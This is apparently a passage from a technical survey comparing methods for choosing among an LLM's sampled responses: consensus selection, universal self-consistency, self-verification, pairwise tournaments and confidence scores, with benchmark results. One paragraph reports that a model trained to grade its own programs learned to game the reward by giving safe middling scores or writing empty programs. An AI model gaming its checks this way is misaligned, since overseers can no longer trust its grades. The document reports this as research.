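Choi and Li tested ModeX on summarising 300 news articles, solving the 164 Python problems in HumanEval, and solving 300 problems from MATH-500. They used Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, but replaced Llama with CodeLlama-7B for the programming problems. The table shows word overlap with a reference summary (ROUGE-1), the percentage of programs that passed their tests, and the percentage of mathematics answers that were correct. Every selector chose from 16 samples.

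| Model and selector | Summaries | HumanEval | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, single sample (average) | 33.0 | 69.9% | 71.0% |
| Qwen, language model as judge | 32.7 | 65.2% | 74.7% |
| Qwen, ModeX | 34.3 | 75.6% | 78.0% |
| Qwen, reward-model best-of-16 | 33.5 | – | 82.0% |
| Llama, single sample (average) | 34.0 | 18.3% | 38.8% |
| Llama, language model as judge | 34.5 | 7.3% | 38.7% |
| Llama, ModeX | 35.8 | 32.3% | 49.3% |
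| Llama, reward-model best-of-16 | 35.7 | – | 63.0% |

ModeX beat single samples and the judge on all three tasks. On mathematics, best-of-16 with a process reward model still beat ModeX by 4 points with Qwen and by nearly 14 points with Llama. Choi and Li did not run best-of-16 on HumanEval because they found no good reward model for code.

ModeX scored slightly higher than the reward model on summaries, but the measure used, ROUGE-1, favours ModeX. ModeX picks the summary that shares the most words with the other summaries, and ROUGE-1 counts the words a summary shares with a reference. The reward model picks by learned preference, which may favour a good summary with unusual wording.

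The programming gains may partly come from avoiding malformed output. With a single sample, Qwen2.5-14B passed only 30% of the HumanEval problems, compared with 70% for its smaller relative, and the larger model's rate varied widely from run to run. A larger model would normally do better, so the gap suggests formatting errors more than programming errors. A selector that avoids unusual responses would help with formatting errors, but the benefit might disappear with a model that always follows the required format.

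The experiment also lacks two comparisons. It did not test plain MBR decoding with the same word overlap, so we can't tell whether the splitting adds anything. The mathematics problems have short final answers, so the experiment could also have tested a simple vote, which might have done as well.

When Choi and Li replaced word overlap with sentence embeddings as the similarity measure, Qwen's accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 78.0% to 70.7%, about the accuracy of a single sample. The embeddings of two solutions may be close because both discuss the same problem, even when their answers differ.

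A faster version, ModeX-Lite, compares the unfinished responses every 100 tokens and stops generating those outside the larger group. With 16 samples, it took 9.1 seconds per summary, compared with 5.5 for a single response and 11.1 for best-of-N with a reward model. It raised Qwen's HumanEval score to 78.7%, but scored below the full method on MATH-500 with both models.

### Sampling from several prompts

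Heineman and colleagues vary the prompt to get varied candidates without the mistakes that a high temperature causes. For simplifying sentences, they wrote ten instructions and had GPT-4 Turbo paraphrase them into a larger set. For programming, they paraphrased each problem's instructions, and for translation they changed the worked examples in the prompt. They then pool the samples from all the prompts and use MBR decoding to choose from the pool.

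On HumanEval with 20 candidates, using several prompts instead of one raised the share of solved problems from 61.6% to 68.9% for CodeLlama-70B, and from 81.7% to 82.9% for GPT-4, a gain of two problems. GPT-4 also gained little in translation, but it improved by about five points on simplification. Heineman and colleagues suggest that stronger models may gain less because they write similar responses however the prompt is worded.

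The choice of prompts also matters. Using ten prompts picked at random from the bank gave slightly worse results on programming and simplification than using one prompt. The better versions favour prompts that often produced the highest-scoring output on a separate set of inputs. On simplification and translation, the method depends on an external evaluator twice, because a trained metric supplies those scores and also serves as the utility function.

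Simplifying one sentence with this method took 184 seconds on a single graphics processor with 100 candidates, compared with 2 seconds for ordinary generation. Heineman and colleagues could speed up sampling by running it in parallel, which left the pairwise comparisons as the bottleneck for large pools.

### Building an answer instead of picking one

The response with the highest expected utility may be one the model never sampled. Mangu, Brill and Stolcke objected in *Finding Consensus in Speech Recognition* that choosing from a list of whole sentences limits the result to a small set, and they argued for maximising the probability of individual words instead.

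*Task-Awareness Improves LLM Generations and Uncertainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and Günnemann, 2026) applies the same idea to language models. The method converts each response into a simpler structure, such as a set of answers, and computes the structure with the lowest average distance from the samples. For sets, the distance is the number of items that appear in one set but not the other, and the best set contains every item that at least half the samples include.

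Suppose the question is which oceans border the United States, and three samples answer {Pacific, Atlantic}, {Atlantic, Arctic} and {Pacific, Arctic}. Each ocean appears in two of the three samples, so the constructed answer is {Pacific, Atlantic, Arctic}, which is correct even though no sample gave it. Its distance from each sample is 1, whereas the best sampled answer has an average distance of 4/3. If the samples were instead {Pacific}, {Atlantic} and {Indian}, no ocean would appear in at least half of them, and the constructed answer would be the empty set, which amounts to declining to answer.

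The best structure has a simple formula in several other cases:

- For a single label, it is the most frequent one, so the method is the same as voting.
- For a network of facts extracted from a summary, it keeps each fact that at least half the samples include.
- For sentence embeddings, it is the average vector, rescaled to length 1.

These formulas need one pass through the samples instead of a comparison of every pair. The method can return a response outside the pool, so it isn't strictly a selector, and oracle accuracy doesn't limit it.

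Tomov and colleagues tested four Gemma and Qwen models with 20 samples per prompt. On questions with several correct answers, the constructed set was 5% to 13% closer to the reference set than the best choice among the samples. The F1 score, which balances missing answers against wrong ones, improved much less, by at most 0.006. The advantage over beam search was largest where the samples disagreed most.

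The method needs a reliable way to convert text into the structure, which sometimes requires another language model. Converting the result back into text can be harder. In translation, Tomov and colleagues could compute the average vector but had no direct way to turn it into a sentence, so they used the sample closest to it. That sample scored almost the same on COMET as the translation that ordinary MBR decoding picked.

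## Asking the model to pick or grade its own responses

A developer can also show the sampled responses to the model that wrote them and ask it which one to return. Unlike a vote, this can in principle select a correct answer that occurs only once, but only if the model can recognise a correct answer to a question it often gets wrong. The three main procedures differ in how many responses they show the model at a time.

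| Procedure | Responses per prompt | What the model writes | Calls for N responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal self-consistency (USC) | All N | Its choice of the most consistent response | 1 |
| Pointwise self-evaluation | One | A grade, or a verdict of true or false | N per round of grading |
| Pairwise comparison | Two | A preference, or a rating for each | N − 1 for a knockout, N(N − 1)/2 for every pair |

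### Universal self-consistency

*Universal Self-Consistency for Large Language Model Generation* (Chen, Aksitov and colleagues, 2023) introduced USC, which extends voting to free text. The developer puts the sampled responses into one prompt and asks the model to pick the most consistent one, so no program has to extract or match answers. In one example, every response gave a different list of names, and the model picked the response whose names occurred most often in the others.

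Chen and colleagues tested two models of the time with eight samples per question. For the two programming tasks, the vote in the table counts the results of running the programs, while USC used only the code. TruthfulQA asks questions that invite common misconceptions. Its answers are free text, so a vote isn't possible.

| Task and model | Temperature zero | Vote | USC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, PaLM 2-L | 85.7% | 90.4% | 90.2% |
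| GSM8K, GPT-3.5 | 73.4% | 78.5% | 77.8% |
| MATH, PaLM 2-L | 30.8% | 37.9% | 37.4% |
| MATH, GPT-3.5 | 33.2% | 38.0% | 38.1% |
| Database queries, GPT-3.5 | 42.4% | 45.6% | 45.5% |
| Data-science code, GPT-3.5 | 26.0% | 29.8% | 30.1% |
| TruthfulQA, PaLM 2-L | 62.1% | – | 67.7% |
| TruthfulQA, GPT-3.5 | 79.8% | – | 82.5% |

USC therefore performed about as well as voting where voting was possible, and it also helped on tasks that voting can't handle. On summaries of government reports, it raised word overlap with the reference summary from 38.8 to 40.2. Asking for the most detailed summary instead of the most consistent one raised the overlap to 42.4, although this measure may partly reward length.

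USC's accuracy on GSM8K fell when it used 16 samples instead of eight. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model handles the longer prompt less well and counts imperfectly. Consistent with this, USC's choices agreed with the vote's less often at 16 samples. They recommend using about eight. The model's context length also sets a hard limit on the number of samples, because all the responses have to fit into one prompt. Sixty-four responses of 10,000 tokens each, a normal length for a reasoning model, would take 640,000 tokens.

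Results are similar with a newer model. In *Trust but Verify*, Sedoc, Zhang and Foster (2026) drew eight samples from Claude Sonnet 4.6 for each of the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond. USC scored 81.8% and voting 83.3%, a difference of three questions, and USC needed an extra call. Small models probably do worse, since they are weaker at reading long prompts. In Choi and Li's programming tests with two 7-billion-parameter models, a language-model judge did worse than random choice.

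USC also shares the main weakness of voting. If most of the sampled responses agree on a wrong answer, a model that follows the instruction perfectly will return that answer.

### Grading responses one at a time

In pointwise self-evaluation, the model judges whether each response is correct, rather than whether it agrees with other samples. In an early version, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues showed a model a question with one of its own answers, asked whether the answer was true or false, and used the probability of the token "True" as the score. Large models' scores were fairly well calibrated, meaning that answers scored at 80% were right about 80% of the time. The scores improved when the model first read several of its other samples. In *Self-Evaluation Improves Selective Generation in Large Language Models* (2023), Ren, Zhao and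 colleagues applied the true-or-false question to longer free-text answers and also tried a multiple-choice version with "none of the above" as an option.

Developers now usually let the model reason before it gives a verdict. The verdict then varies from one attempt to the next, so they repeat the check M times and average. If sᵢₘ is the grade that response i gets on attempt m, its score is

ŝᵢ = (1/M) Σₘ sᵢₘ

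and the whole pool takes M × N calls.

Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi (2025), in *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale*, took this a long way with Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro:

1. **Sample.** The model writes 200 responses at T = 1.5.
2. **Check.** For each response, the model makes 50 separate attempts to rewrite it as a theorem with lemmas and proofs, look for errors, and decide whether the final answer is correct. The score is the share of attempts that end in "correct".
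3. **Break near-ties.** If the three best scores are within five percentage points and the answers differ, the model compares those responses in pairs, 100 times per pair. The response that wins the most pairings is returned.

| Questions answered correctly | Single sample | Vote among 200 | Self-verification of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, one exam (15) | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| MATH (500) | 426 | 460 | 467 |
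| LiveBench Math (200) | 104 | 118 | 135 |
| LiveBench Reasoning (140) | 63 | 75 | 97 |

Each score comes from one run, so the four extra correct answers on the AIME contest are weak evidence, but the 22 extra on LiveBench Reasoning are less likely to be luck. A vote among 1,000 responses did no better than a vote among 200 on most of these tests. One AIME problem shows why checking can do better than voting. Of the 200 responses, 124 gave the answer 1 and only one gave the correct answer, 601. Checking gave the majority answer a score of 0.36 and the correct answer 0.98.

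Zhao and colleagues found that on questions with at least one correct response, accuracy rose with the size of the pool. They had expected larger pools to make the choice harder, since each additional wrong response is another chance for an error to pass the check. They attribute the rise to larger pools being more likely to contain a correct response that is also well argued, which is easier to verify. The finding applies to hard questions, because they had removed questions that a vote already got right.

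Checking 200 responses 50 times each took about 130 million output tokens per AIME question, which cost $650 at the prices of the time. Dropping weak candidates after ten checks reduced this to about $200, and using the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash as the checker reduced it to $12.

The grades also tend to bunch near the top. On MATH, the three best responses averaged nearly 90%, which left little difference between their scores. Without the comparisons in step 3, self-verification solved 457 problems, three fewer than the vote.

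### Comparing responses in pairs

When a model reads two solutions together, it can look for errors where they differ. *V1* (Singh, Li et al., 2026) gives an example with 16 programs, four of them correct. When the model graded each program separately, it gave 12 of them 10 out of 10, and the one selected was too slow for large inputs. Comparing the programs in pairs revealed the difference in speed and led to the selection of a correct one.

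Comparing every pair in a pool of 16 takes 120 calls, so Singh and colleagues use a tournament with a fixed budget, often 32 or 48 comparisons. In each comparison the model rates both responses from 1 to 10. If response i gets rᵢ and response j gets rⱼ, the result has the weight

wᵢⱼ = max(|rᵢ − rⱼ| / 9, τ)

where τ is a small minimum that stops near-ties from counting for nothing. A response's score is its weighted share of wins, with a tie counting as half a win. Suppose a response beats one opponent by 9 to 3 and loses to another by 5 to 6. The weights are 6/9 and 1/9, so its score is 6/7, or 0.86, although it won only half its matches.

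The tournament first gives every response a minimum number of matches. It then sorts the responses by score and pairs neighbours that haven't been compared, as in a Swiss-system chess tournament, because a match between two closely ranked responses gives the most information about their order.

With 16 samples from GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model, pairwise comparison solved 73.3% of the problems in CodeContests, compared with 66.1% for pointwise grading on the same 1-to-10 scale. Pairwise comparison also did better when Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote eight patches for each of 300 GitHub issues and judged them from the issue description and code changes alone. The patches it selected fixed 33.3% of the issues, compared with 28.3% for pointwise grading and 26.3% for always using the first patch.

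*Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (Guan and Du, 2026) uses a knockout instead, which needs only seven matches for eight responses. In each match, a judge model compares two responses using five prompts, each about one aspect, such as logical soundness, factual accuracy or specific mistakes, and the response that wins the majority advances. When GPT-5-mini judged its own responses this way, it solved 64.7% of 150 AIME problems, compared with 53.3% for voting. Gemini 2.5 Flash improved less, from 88.0% to 90.0%. Across mathematics, expert questions and two chess tasks, the tournament beat voting in all ten comparisons where a model judged its own responses.

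The results depended heavily on the wording of the question. In further tests, a smaller model from the same family judged responses by Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2. When the prompt asked only which solution was better, five times per match, the tournament did worse than a simple vote in six of ten comparisons. With the five aspects, it did better than the vote in nine of the ten.

A knockout can also eliminate a correct response after one misjudged match. In Guan and Du's tests, the majority preferred the correct solution in 78% to 92% of matches between a correct and an incorrect one. The only correct response among eight has to win three matches in a row. At 85% per match, it would do so about 61% of the time, compared with 12.5% for random choice. In practice, most pools with a correct response had several, and reshuffling the bracket changed the results only slightly.

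### Order bias and self-preference

Language models often favour a response because of its position in the prompt. In Guan and Du's experiment, GPT-5-mini preferred the first of two GPT-5.2 solutions in only 32% to 36% of cases, depending on the task, where an unbiased judge would be close to 50%. It preferred the first solution 68% of the time when the solutions came from the weaker Qwen3-8B and the problems from another mathematics contest. Because the bias changed direction, a fixed correction would not work. Guan and Du instead run each comparison in both orders and keep the preference only if the two results agree, which doubles the number of calls. USC appears less sensitive to order. When Chen and colleagues shuffled the responses five times, its accuracy on GSM8K varied by only about 0.3 points.

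Self-preference is a model's tendency to rate its own output too highly. It would do little harm here if it raised every grade equally, because all the candidates come from the same model. It does harm when the model repeatedly makes the same mistake and also gives high grades to responses that contain it.

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, measured this with 37 open models on nine tasks. They imagine a developer who keeps sampling until the checker accepts a response, and define

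verifier gain = (share of accepted responses that are correct) − (share of all responses that are correct)

Suppose 60% of a model's responses are correct, and the checker accepts 90% of the correct responses and 40% of the wrong ones. Then 77% of the accepted responses are correct, a gain of 17 percentage points. If the checker instead accepts 90% of the wrong ones, only 60% of the accepted responses are correct, so there is no gain, even if the checker gives its judgments high confidence scores.

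Models gained least from checking their own responses, somewhat more from a checker in the same family, and most from a checker in another family. Checkers accepted more wrong answers the more closely their own solutions resembled those of the model they were checking. Self-checking added almost nothing for the strongest reasoning models in the study. Lu and colleagues suggest that these models already check their work while answering. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's responses and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1% to 2% of responses from two older model families.

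Sedoc and colleagues found a similar leniency in Claude Sonnet 4.6. When the model had to write an answer with supporting claims and check those claims in the same response, it always accepted the answer until the prompt required at least one challenge. With that requirement, 83.9% of accepted answers were right, compared with 70.3% of the rest. When the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 did the checking in a separate conversation, the figures were 84.2% and 52.2%, so its verdicts separated right answers from wrong ones much better.

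Differences between the experiments may explain why these findings seem to conflict with the large gains that Zhao and colleagues reported. Lu and colleagues asked for one verdict on a single response. Zhao and colleagues had the model rewrite each solution, checked it 50 times, and settled close cases by comparing responses. Gemini 1.5 Pro also predates models that routinely check their work while answering. Singh and colleagues still found gains on reasoning models, but they had the models compare responses instead of judging each one separately.

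### Errors that repetition can't remove

Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation*, tested how far more checking can go. Take one correct and one wrong response from a pool, and let p be the chance that a round of scoring puts the wrong one level with or above the correct one. The expected ranking error for the pair is p, which splits into two parts:

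p = p² + p(1 − p)

The first part is the squared bias, and the second is the variance, which measures how much the ranking changes from one round to the next. Averaging more grades makes the ranking more stable. If the correct response has the higher average grade, p falls towards 0 and both parts disappear. If the wrong response has the higher average grade, p rises towards 1, so the variance still disappears, but the bias grows until the model ranks the pair wrongly every time.

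In tests on pools of 128 responses from two open models, variance kept falling as the checking budget grew, while bias fell at first and then levelled off. Buvanesh and colleagues estimate that with unlimited checking, bias would make up 91% to 99% of the remaining ranking error.

Buvanesh and colleagues' method shuffles the pool, has the model score the responses in groups of four, and repeats this with new groups. It beat both pointwise grading and V1's tournament by 2 to 7 points on contest mathematics and puzzles, and all three reached similar accuracy on code. Neither random pairing nor pairing closely ranked responses is clearly better. Singh and colleagues found that pairing closely ranked responses did better, by 76.3% to 72.5% on 131 programming problems. Buvanesh and colleagues found that it gave less consistent rankings than random pairing at the same cost, though it sometimes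 had lower bias on code.

Even the best version stayed 14.3 points below oracle accuracy on average. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a stronger model, made eight attempts at each task in Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, and compared summaries of them, but its accuracy still levelled off about nine points below the oracle's. In a preliminary test, replacing a small model's judgements with those of other models reduced the bias, but this again requires a second network.

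The bias is worst on questions the model rarely gets right. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Candidate supply and answer selection shape the value of LLM judging*, had DeepSeek-V4-Flash rank its own answers to 15,336 questions. On the questions with the smallest share of correct samples, it ranked a correct response above a wrong one less than half the time. The pattern remained when every pool contained two correct and six wrong responses, so the cause was the question and not the number of correct responses in the pool.

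Self-ranking can still beat voting overall, because voting almost never succeeds on such questions either. With eight samples, the response DeepSeek ranked first was correct 69.0% of the time, compared with 63.8% for voting. The lead was 13.5 points with two samples and was gone by 16. Where most samples were correct, ranking lowered accuracy by 3.2 points. Each sampling prompt asked the model to consider a different answer option, which may have spread out the votes and so favoured self-ranking.

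Even small models can sometimes pick out a correct answer that loses the vote among their samples. *From Discovery to Decision* (2026) examines 268 pools of 12 samples in which the correct answer appeared but trailed by too much for four more votes to make it win. Five small open models read the distinct answers from their own pools, each listed once with one rationale and no vote count. They picked the correct answer in 34% of these pools, while voting would have picked it in none.

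### Where checking is easier than solving

The case for self-evaluation often rests on the idea that checking an answer is easier than finding one. This is plainly true of some tasks, such as Sudoku, where filling in a grid can take a long search but checking a completed one takes a single pass over its rows, columns and boxes. In experiments by Lu and colleagues, verifier gains were larger on two sets of mathematics problems, Sudoku and a similar logic puzzle than on the other tasks. Gains were smaller on matrix multiplication, since the usual way to check a product is to compute it again, and on factual questions, because a model that doesn't know the answer has no independent way to check it. But when models checked their own responses, the gains were small on every kind of task.

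Zhao and colleagues found that results varied similarly between tasks. On puzzles about who is lying, self-verification raised accuracy to 91.8%, from 75.5% with the vote. On olympiad questions, accuracy fell from 25.0% to 22.7%, a difference of one question. They attribute the drop to an unusual question format.

When a model ranks responses to multiple-choice questions, it may not be checking the reasoning much. Ji and colleagues took 713 pools in which wrong answers outnumbered correct ones and removed parts of each response before DeepSeek ranked them. DeepSeek ranked a correct response above a wrong one 68.4% of the time when it saw the full responses, and 65.4% of the time when it saw only the answers. A model that sees only the answers has to work out the question again, so most of its ability to judge here seems to come from solving the question itself, and it will tend to misjudge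 responses to the questions it fails to solve.

The answers a weak checker accepts can even be right less often than the ones it doesn't. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, Sedoc and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 check answers by Claude Sonnet 4.6. The answers Haiku accepted without a revision were right 15.2% of the time, and the others 22.3%. The researchers suggest that Haiku challenged claims it partly understood and accepted those it couldn't assess.

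### Training a model to check itself

Developers can directly train a model to pick or grade its own responses. Singh and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model to write programs and to compare pairs of its own programs, with test results as the reward. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, it reached 53.9% with pairwise selection, compared with 47.4% for a model trained to grade programs one at a time. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that training a model to verify its own mathematics answers made its verdicts useful for selection and improved the answers themselves.

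This training makes self-grading less distinct from using a reward model, since it needs responses labeled as correct or incorrect, as Cobbe and colleagues' verifier did. It also creates an incentive to cheat. Singh and colleagues had to keep the model from learning to give every program a safe middling score, or to write empty programs because it could easily mark them as wrong.

### Self-checks before the final choice

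A model can also check responses before they are complete. Buvanesh and colleagues had GPT-OSS-20B score its unfinished solutions every 2,048 tokens and drop the lowest-scoring quarter each time. On programming problems, this method beat a trained process reward model and a selector based on token probabilities by at least ten points, although the reward model had been trained on mathematical data. On an easier mathematics contest, the token-probability selector did about as well as self-scoring.

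For proofs, where a correct conclusion isn't enough, some systems use the model's check to guide revision instead of selection. In *Achieving Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Reasoning via Simple and Unified Scaling* (2026), the model drafts a proof, writes a report of its errors and gaps, and revises it. The loop ends when the proof passes the model's check repeatedly or the budget runs out. Neither this loop nor repeated grading will remove an error that the model consistently overlooks.

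## Scoring responses by the model's token probabilities

A developer can also score a response by how confident the model was in each token while writing it. This needs no further prompts or second network, and it works for any kind of text. But the scores measure confidence in the next token, and a model can be confident at every step of a wrong solution.

### Four measures of confidence

Let n be the number of tokens in a response, yᵢ the token at position i, and pᵢ(j) the probability that the model gave token j at that position. The simplest score is the average log-probability of the tokens the model wrote:

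AvgLogP = (1/n) Σᵢ log pᵢ(yᵢ)

Dividing by n stops long responses from scoring lower merely because they contain more tokens. Perplexity puts the same information on another scale:

Perplexity = exp(−AvgLogP)

If a response has three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, its average log-probability is −0.34 and its perplexity is 1.41. The response with the highest average log-probability always has the lowest perplexity, so the two measures select the same response.

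Entropy and self-certainty use the whole distribution, including the tokens that the model did not write. The entropy at position i is

Hᵢ = −Σⱼ pᵢ(j) log pᵢ(j)

The entropy of the model's next-token distribution is zero when one token has all the probability and highest when every token is equally likely. A selector averages this entropy over the tokens of each response and picks the response with the lowest average.

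Kang and colleagues introduced self-certainty, which measures how far the model's distributions lie from a uniform one. With V for the number of tokens in the vocabulary, the formula is

Self-certainty = −(1/(nV)) Σᵢ Σⱼ log(V · pᵢ(j))

At each position, this is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the model's distribution from the uniform one, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. The score is zero if every token has probability 1/V at every position, and a higher score means more certainty.

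All four measures average over the response, which can hide a single decisive mistake. In a response of 1,000 tokens with an average log-probability of −0.2, changing one token's log-probability to −5 lowers the average by only 0.005. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero et al., 2026) proves a related result for a common type of language model. If the model can copy some infinitely long string of bits with complete certainty, there are other long strings that it copies wrongly, even though its log-perplexity on them approaches zero. The paper is about choosing between models by their perplexity on the correct text, but averaging causes the same problem when choosing between responses.

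### A vocabulary of four tokens

Entropy and self-certainty can disagree about which of two distributions is more certain. Suppose the vocabulary has only four tokens:

| Distribution | Entropy | Self-certainty |
|---|---|---|
| One clear favourite: 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.17 | 2.08 |
| Near coin flip: 0.5, 0.4999, 0.00005, 0.00005 | 0.69 | 3.91 |

Entropy rates the model as much more certain in the first case, and most people would agree. Self-certainty gives the higher score to the second case, the near coin flip. Entropy weights each token's log-probability by the token's probability, so very unlikely tokens hardly count. Self-certainty weights all tokens equally, and the logarithm of a tiny probability is a large negative number. In the near coin flip, each of the two very unlikely tokens adds 2.13 to the score, while each of the two plausible ones subtracts only 0.17.

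The effect matters more in a real vocabulary, which may have over 100,000 tokens, nearly all of them implausible at any given position. In terms of the logits zⱼ, self-certainty at one position equals

log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ) − z̄ − log V

where z̄ is the average logit. When one token dominates, the first term is close to that token's logit. Self-certainty is then roughly the distance from the top logit to the average logit, apart from a constant, and the average depends mostly on tokens that the model would never write.

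Kang and colleagues give a theoretical reason for using the score anyway. They prove that a small training step that makes a desired token more likely also raises self-certainty if and only if the token's probability is greater than Σⱼ p(j)². For the distribution with one clear favourite, this threshold is 0.94. Training on the favourite therefore raises self-certainty, while training on any of the other three tokens lowers it at first. The result helps explain why training makes a model more certain of tokens that already have high probability. It doesn't show that correct responses have higher self-certainty than wrong ones, because a model can give a wrong token high probability.

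### Results with self-certainty

Kang and colleagues tested the score mainly on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The table gives accuracy with 64 samples per question on GSM8K, MATH and CRUXEval-O, and includes Borda voting, which combines self-certainty with a vote. In CRUXEval-O, the model predicts the output of short Python programs.

| Selector | GSM8K | MATH | CRUXEval-O |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single response at temperature zero | 84.0% | 48.0% | 39.9% |
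| Lowest perplexity | 87.8% | 52.0% | 45.1% |
| Highest self-certainty | 88.9% | 56.7% | 45.8% |
| Voting | 91.0% | 63.4% | 50.4% |
| Borda voting, p = 1.2 | 91.0% | 64.1% | 50.9% |
| General reward model (3 billion parameters) | 89.9% | – | 39.6% |
| Process reward model for mathematics (7 billion) | 95.2% | – | 48.6% |

Self-certainty alone beat perplexity on all three tests but did worse than voting, by almost seven points on MATH. Its accuracy improved with larger pools, rising on MATH from 54.6% with eight samples to 56.7% with 64, while the accuracy of perplexity fell from 53.3% to 52.0%.

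Perplexity also tended to favour responses that never reached an answer. These often repeat themselves, and once a model has begun to repeat a phrase, it assigns a very high probability to the next repetition. Self-certainty gave such responses low scores. The difference didn't affect the accuracies in the table, because Kang and colleagues excluded responses without an answer before selecting, but it could matter where a program can't detect unfinished responses. Self-certainty was also nearly unrelated to response length, whereas perplexity, entropy and the other measures compared favoured longer responses.

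The experiments compared self-certainty with reward models only on GSM8K and CRUXEval-O, so the MATH and code-generation results don't show how the two methods compare on those tasks. The process reward model beat self-certainty on both GSM8K and CRUXEval-O. The general reward model was one point better than self-certainty on GSM8K and six points worse on CRUXEval-O, where it did no better than a single response.

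Self-certainty is more useful for code generation, where voting doesn't work if every sampled program is different. On LiveCodeBench, picking the program with the highest self-certainty beat USC and the program generated at temperature zero, with both Llama and the larger Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. Accuracy rose with the number of samples but stayed well below the oracle's. USC did worse than temperature zero with Llama and better with Qwen, which suggests that the smaller model could not judge which program was most consistent.

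In one of Kang and colleagues' examples, a correct response and an incorrect one differ in self-certainty by only 4%. The problem is to find the total price of 16 glasses at $5 each, with every second glass at 60% of the price. The correct response answers $64 and scores 17.81. The incorrect one applies the discount again to each successive glass, answers $12.50, and scores 17.13. The correct response is also laid out differently, with numbered steps followed by an answer in the requested format, so the reasoning may not account for the whole difference in score.

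### Borda voting

Self-certainty and voting use different information, so Kang and colleagues combined them. Adding up the self-certainty scores for each answer gave 63.5% on MATH, compared with 63.4% for a plain vote. When the scores are within a few per cent of one another, adding them is almost the same as counting responses. Averaging the scores for each answer was far worse, at 32.9%, because an answer that occurs only once can win if its response has a very high score.

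Their method uses ranks instead, as in a Borda count, an election method that gives candidates points for their positions on each ballot. The program ranks the N responses by self-certainty and gives the response at rank r a vote of

v(r) = (N − r + 1)ᵖ

The answer with the largest total wins. At p = 0 every response has one vote, so the method is ordinary voting. As p grows, the most confident response counts for more, until it alone decides the result.

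Take the example pool from the first section, and suppose the three responses with the correct answer, 64, have confidence ranks 1, 2 and 4, the four with 50 have ranks 3, 5, 6 and 7, and the one with 12 has rank 8. The totals are:

| p | Total for 64 (correct) | Total for 50 | Total for 12 | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 50 |
| 0.3 | 5.28 | 5.85 | 1 | 50 |
| 1 | 8 + 7 + 5 = 20 | 6 + 4 + 3 + 2 = 15 | 1 | 64 |

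The winner changes when p is just under 0.5. Kang and colleagues suggest p = 0.3 for pools of up to 16 responses and p = 1.2 for pools of 32 or more, so their rule would return the wrong answer here. But a larger p is not always safer. If 50 were correct, p = 1 would turn a correct vote into a wrong one.

The measured gains of Borda voting over plain voting are small. With 64 samples on MATH, Borda voting scored 0.7 points higher at p = 1.2, the best of the four values in the main comparison, and 3.4 points lower at p = 2. Kang and colleagues recommend choosing p on a few hundred questions from the task at hand, which requires known answers. With a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, Borda voting at p = 1.2 scored 88.1% on medium-difficulty MATH problems and plain voting scored 87.6%, a difference of about five problems in a single trial.

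The gain also doesn't depend much on using self-certainty. On the hardest MATH problems, plain voting scored 38.0%. Borda voting scored 39.4% both with self-certainty and, at a different p, with the sum of squared probabilities, another measure of how concentrated a distribution is.

### DeepConf

A single average over a long response can hide a passage where the reasoning broke down. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Think with Confidence*, therefore score parts of a response separately. Their method, DeepConf, starts with the k most probable tokens at each position and defines the confidence there as

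Cᵢ = −(1/k) Σ log pᵢ(j), taken over the k most probable tokens

This is high when the runners-up are very unlikely. The method then proceeds in three steps:

1. **Score each response.** One version averages Cᵢ over the last 2,048 tokens, called the tail. Another averages it over every window of 2,048 consecutive tokens and keeps the lowest result.
2. **Filter the pool.** The program keeps either the most confident 10% of responses or the most confident 90%.
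3. **Vote.** Each remaining response votes for its answer with a weight equal to its confidence.

The table shows accuracy with 512 responses per question, using tail confidence. HMMT is a mathematics contest like AIME. The last row covers 23 combinations of model and test.

| Model and test | Plain vote | Weighted vote, all responses | Weighted vote, top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-8B, AIME 2025 | 82.3% | 82.4% | 87.4% |
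| DeepSeek-8B, HMMT 2025 | 69.6% | 69.9% | 83.9% |
| Qwen3-32B, HMMT 2025 | 63.3% | 63.4% | 62.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, AIME 2025 | 97.0% | 97.4% | 99.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, HMMT 2025 | 92.9% | 92.9% | 88.9% |
| Average | 83.0% | 83.2% | 84.5% |

Weighting the votes had almost no effect, as Kang and colleagues had found when they added up scores. Discarding 90% of the responses produced nearly all the gain and also caused the losses. If the most confident responses agree on a wrong answer, the filter removes the correct majority that would have outvoted them. Fu and colleagues call these cases "confidently wrong". On HMMT, GPT-OSS-120B fell from 92.9% to 80.3% when the filter used average confidence over the whole response. Keeping 90% of the responses was much safer but helped very little.

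Each of these contests has only 30 problems, so the rise from 97.0% to 99.9% on AIME is about one problem, and the largest gain in the table is about four. Fu and colleagues averaged 64 runs, but every run drew from the same 4,096 responses per problem, so the averaging reduces sampling noise without adding problems.

DeepConf can also save computation. It first generates 16 complete responses and uses them to set a confidence threshold. It then stops any new response whose confidence in the current window falls below the threshold, and stops sampling once one answer has at least 95% of the vote weight. For GPT-OSS-120B on AIME 2025, this used 85% fewer tokens than a vote among 512 responses and scored slightly higher.

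Much of the saving in tokens can come from stopping once the responses agree, which plain voting can also do. With Qwen3-32B on AIME 2024, a plain vote among 512 responses used 200 million tokens. Cutting off low-confidence responses reduced this to 140 million, and also stopping at 95% agreement reduced it to 66 million.

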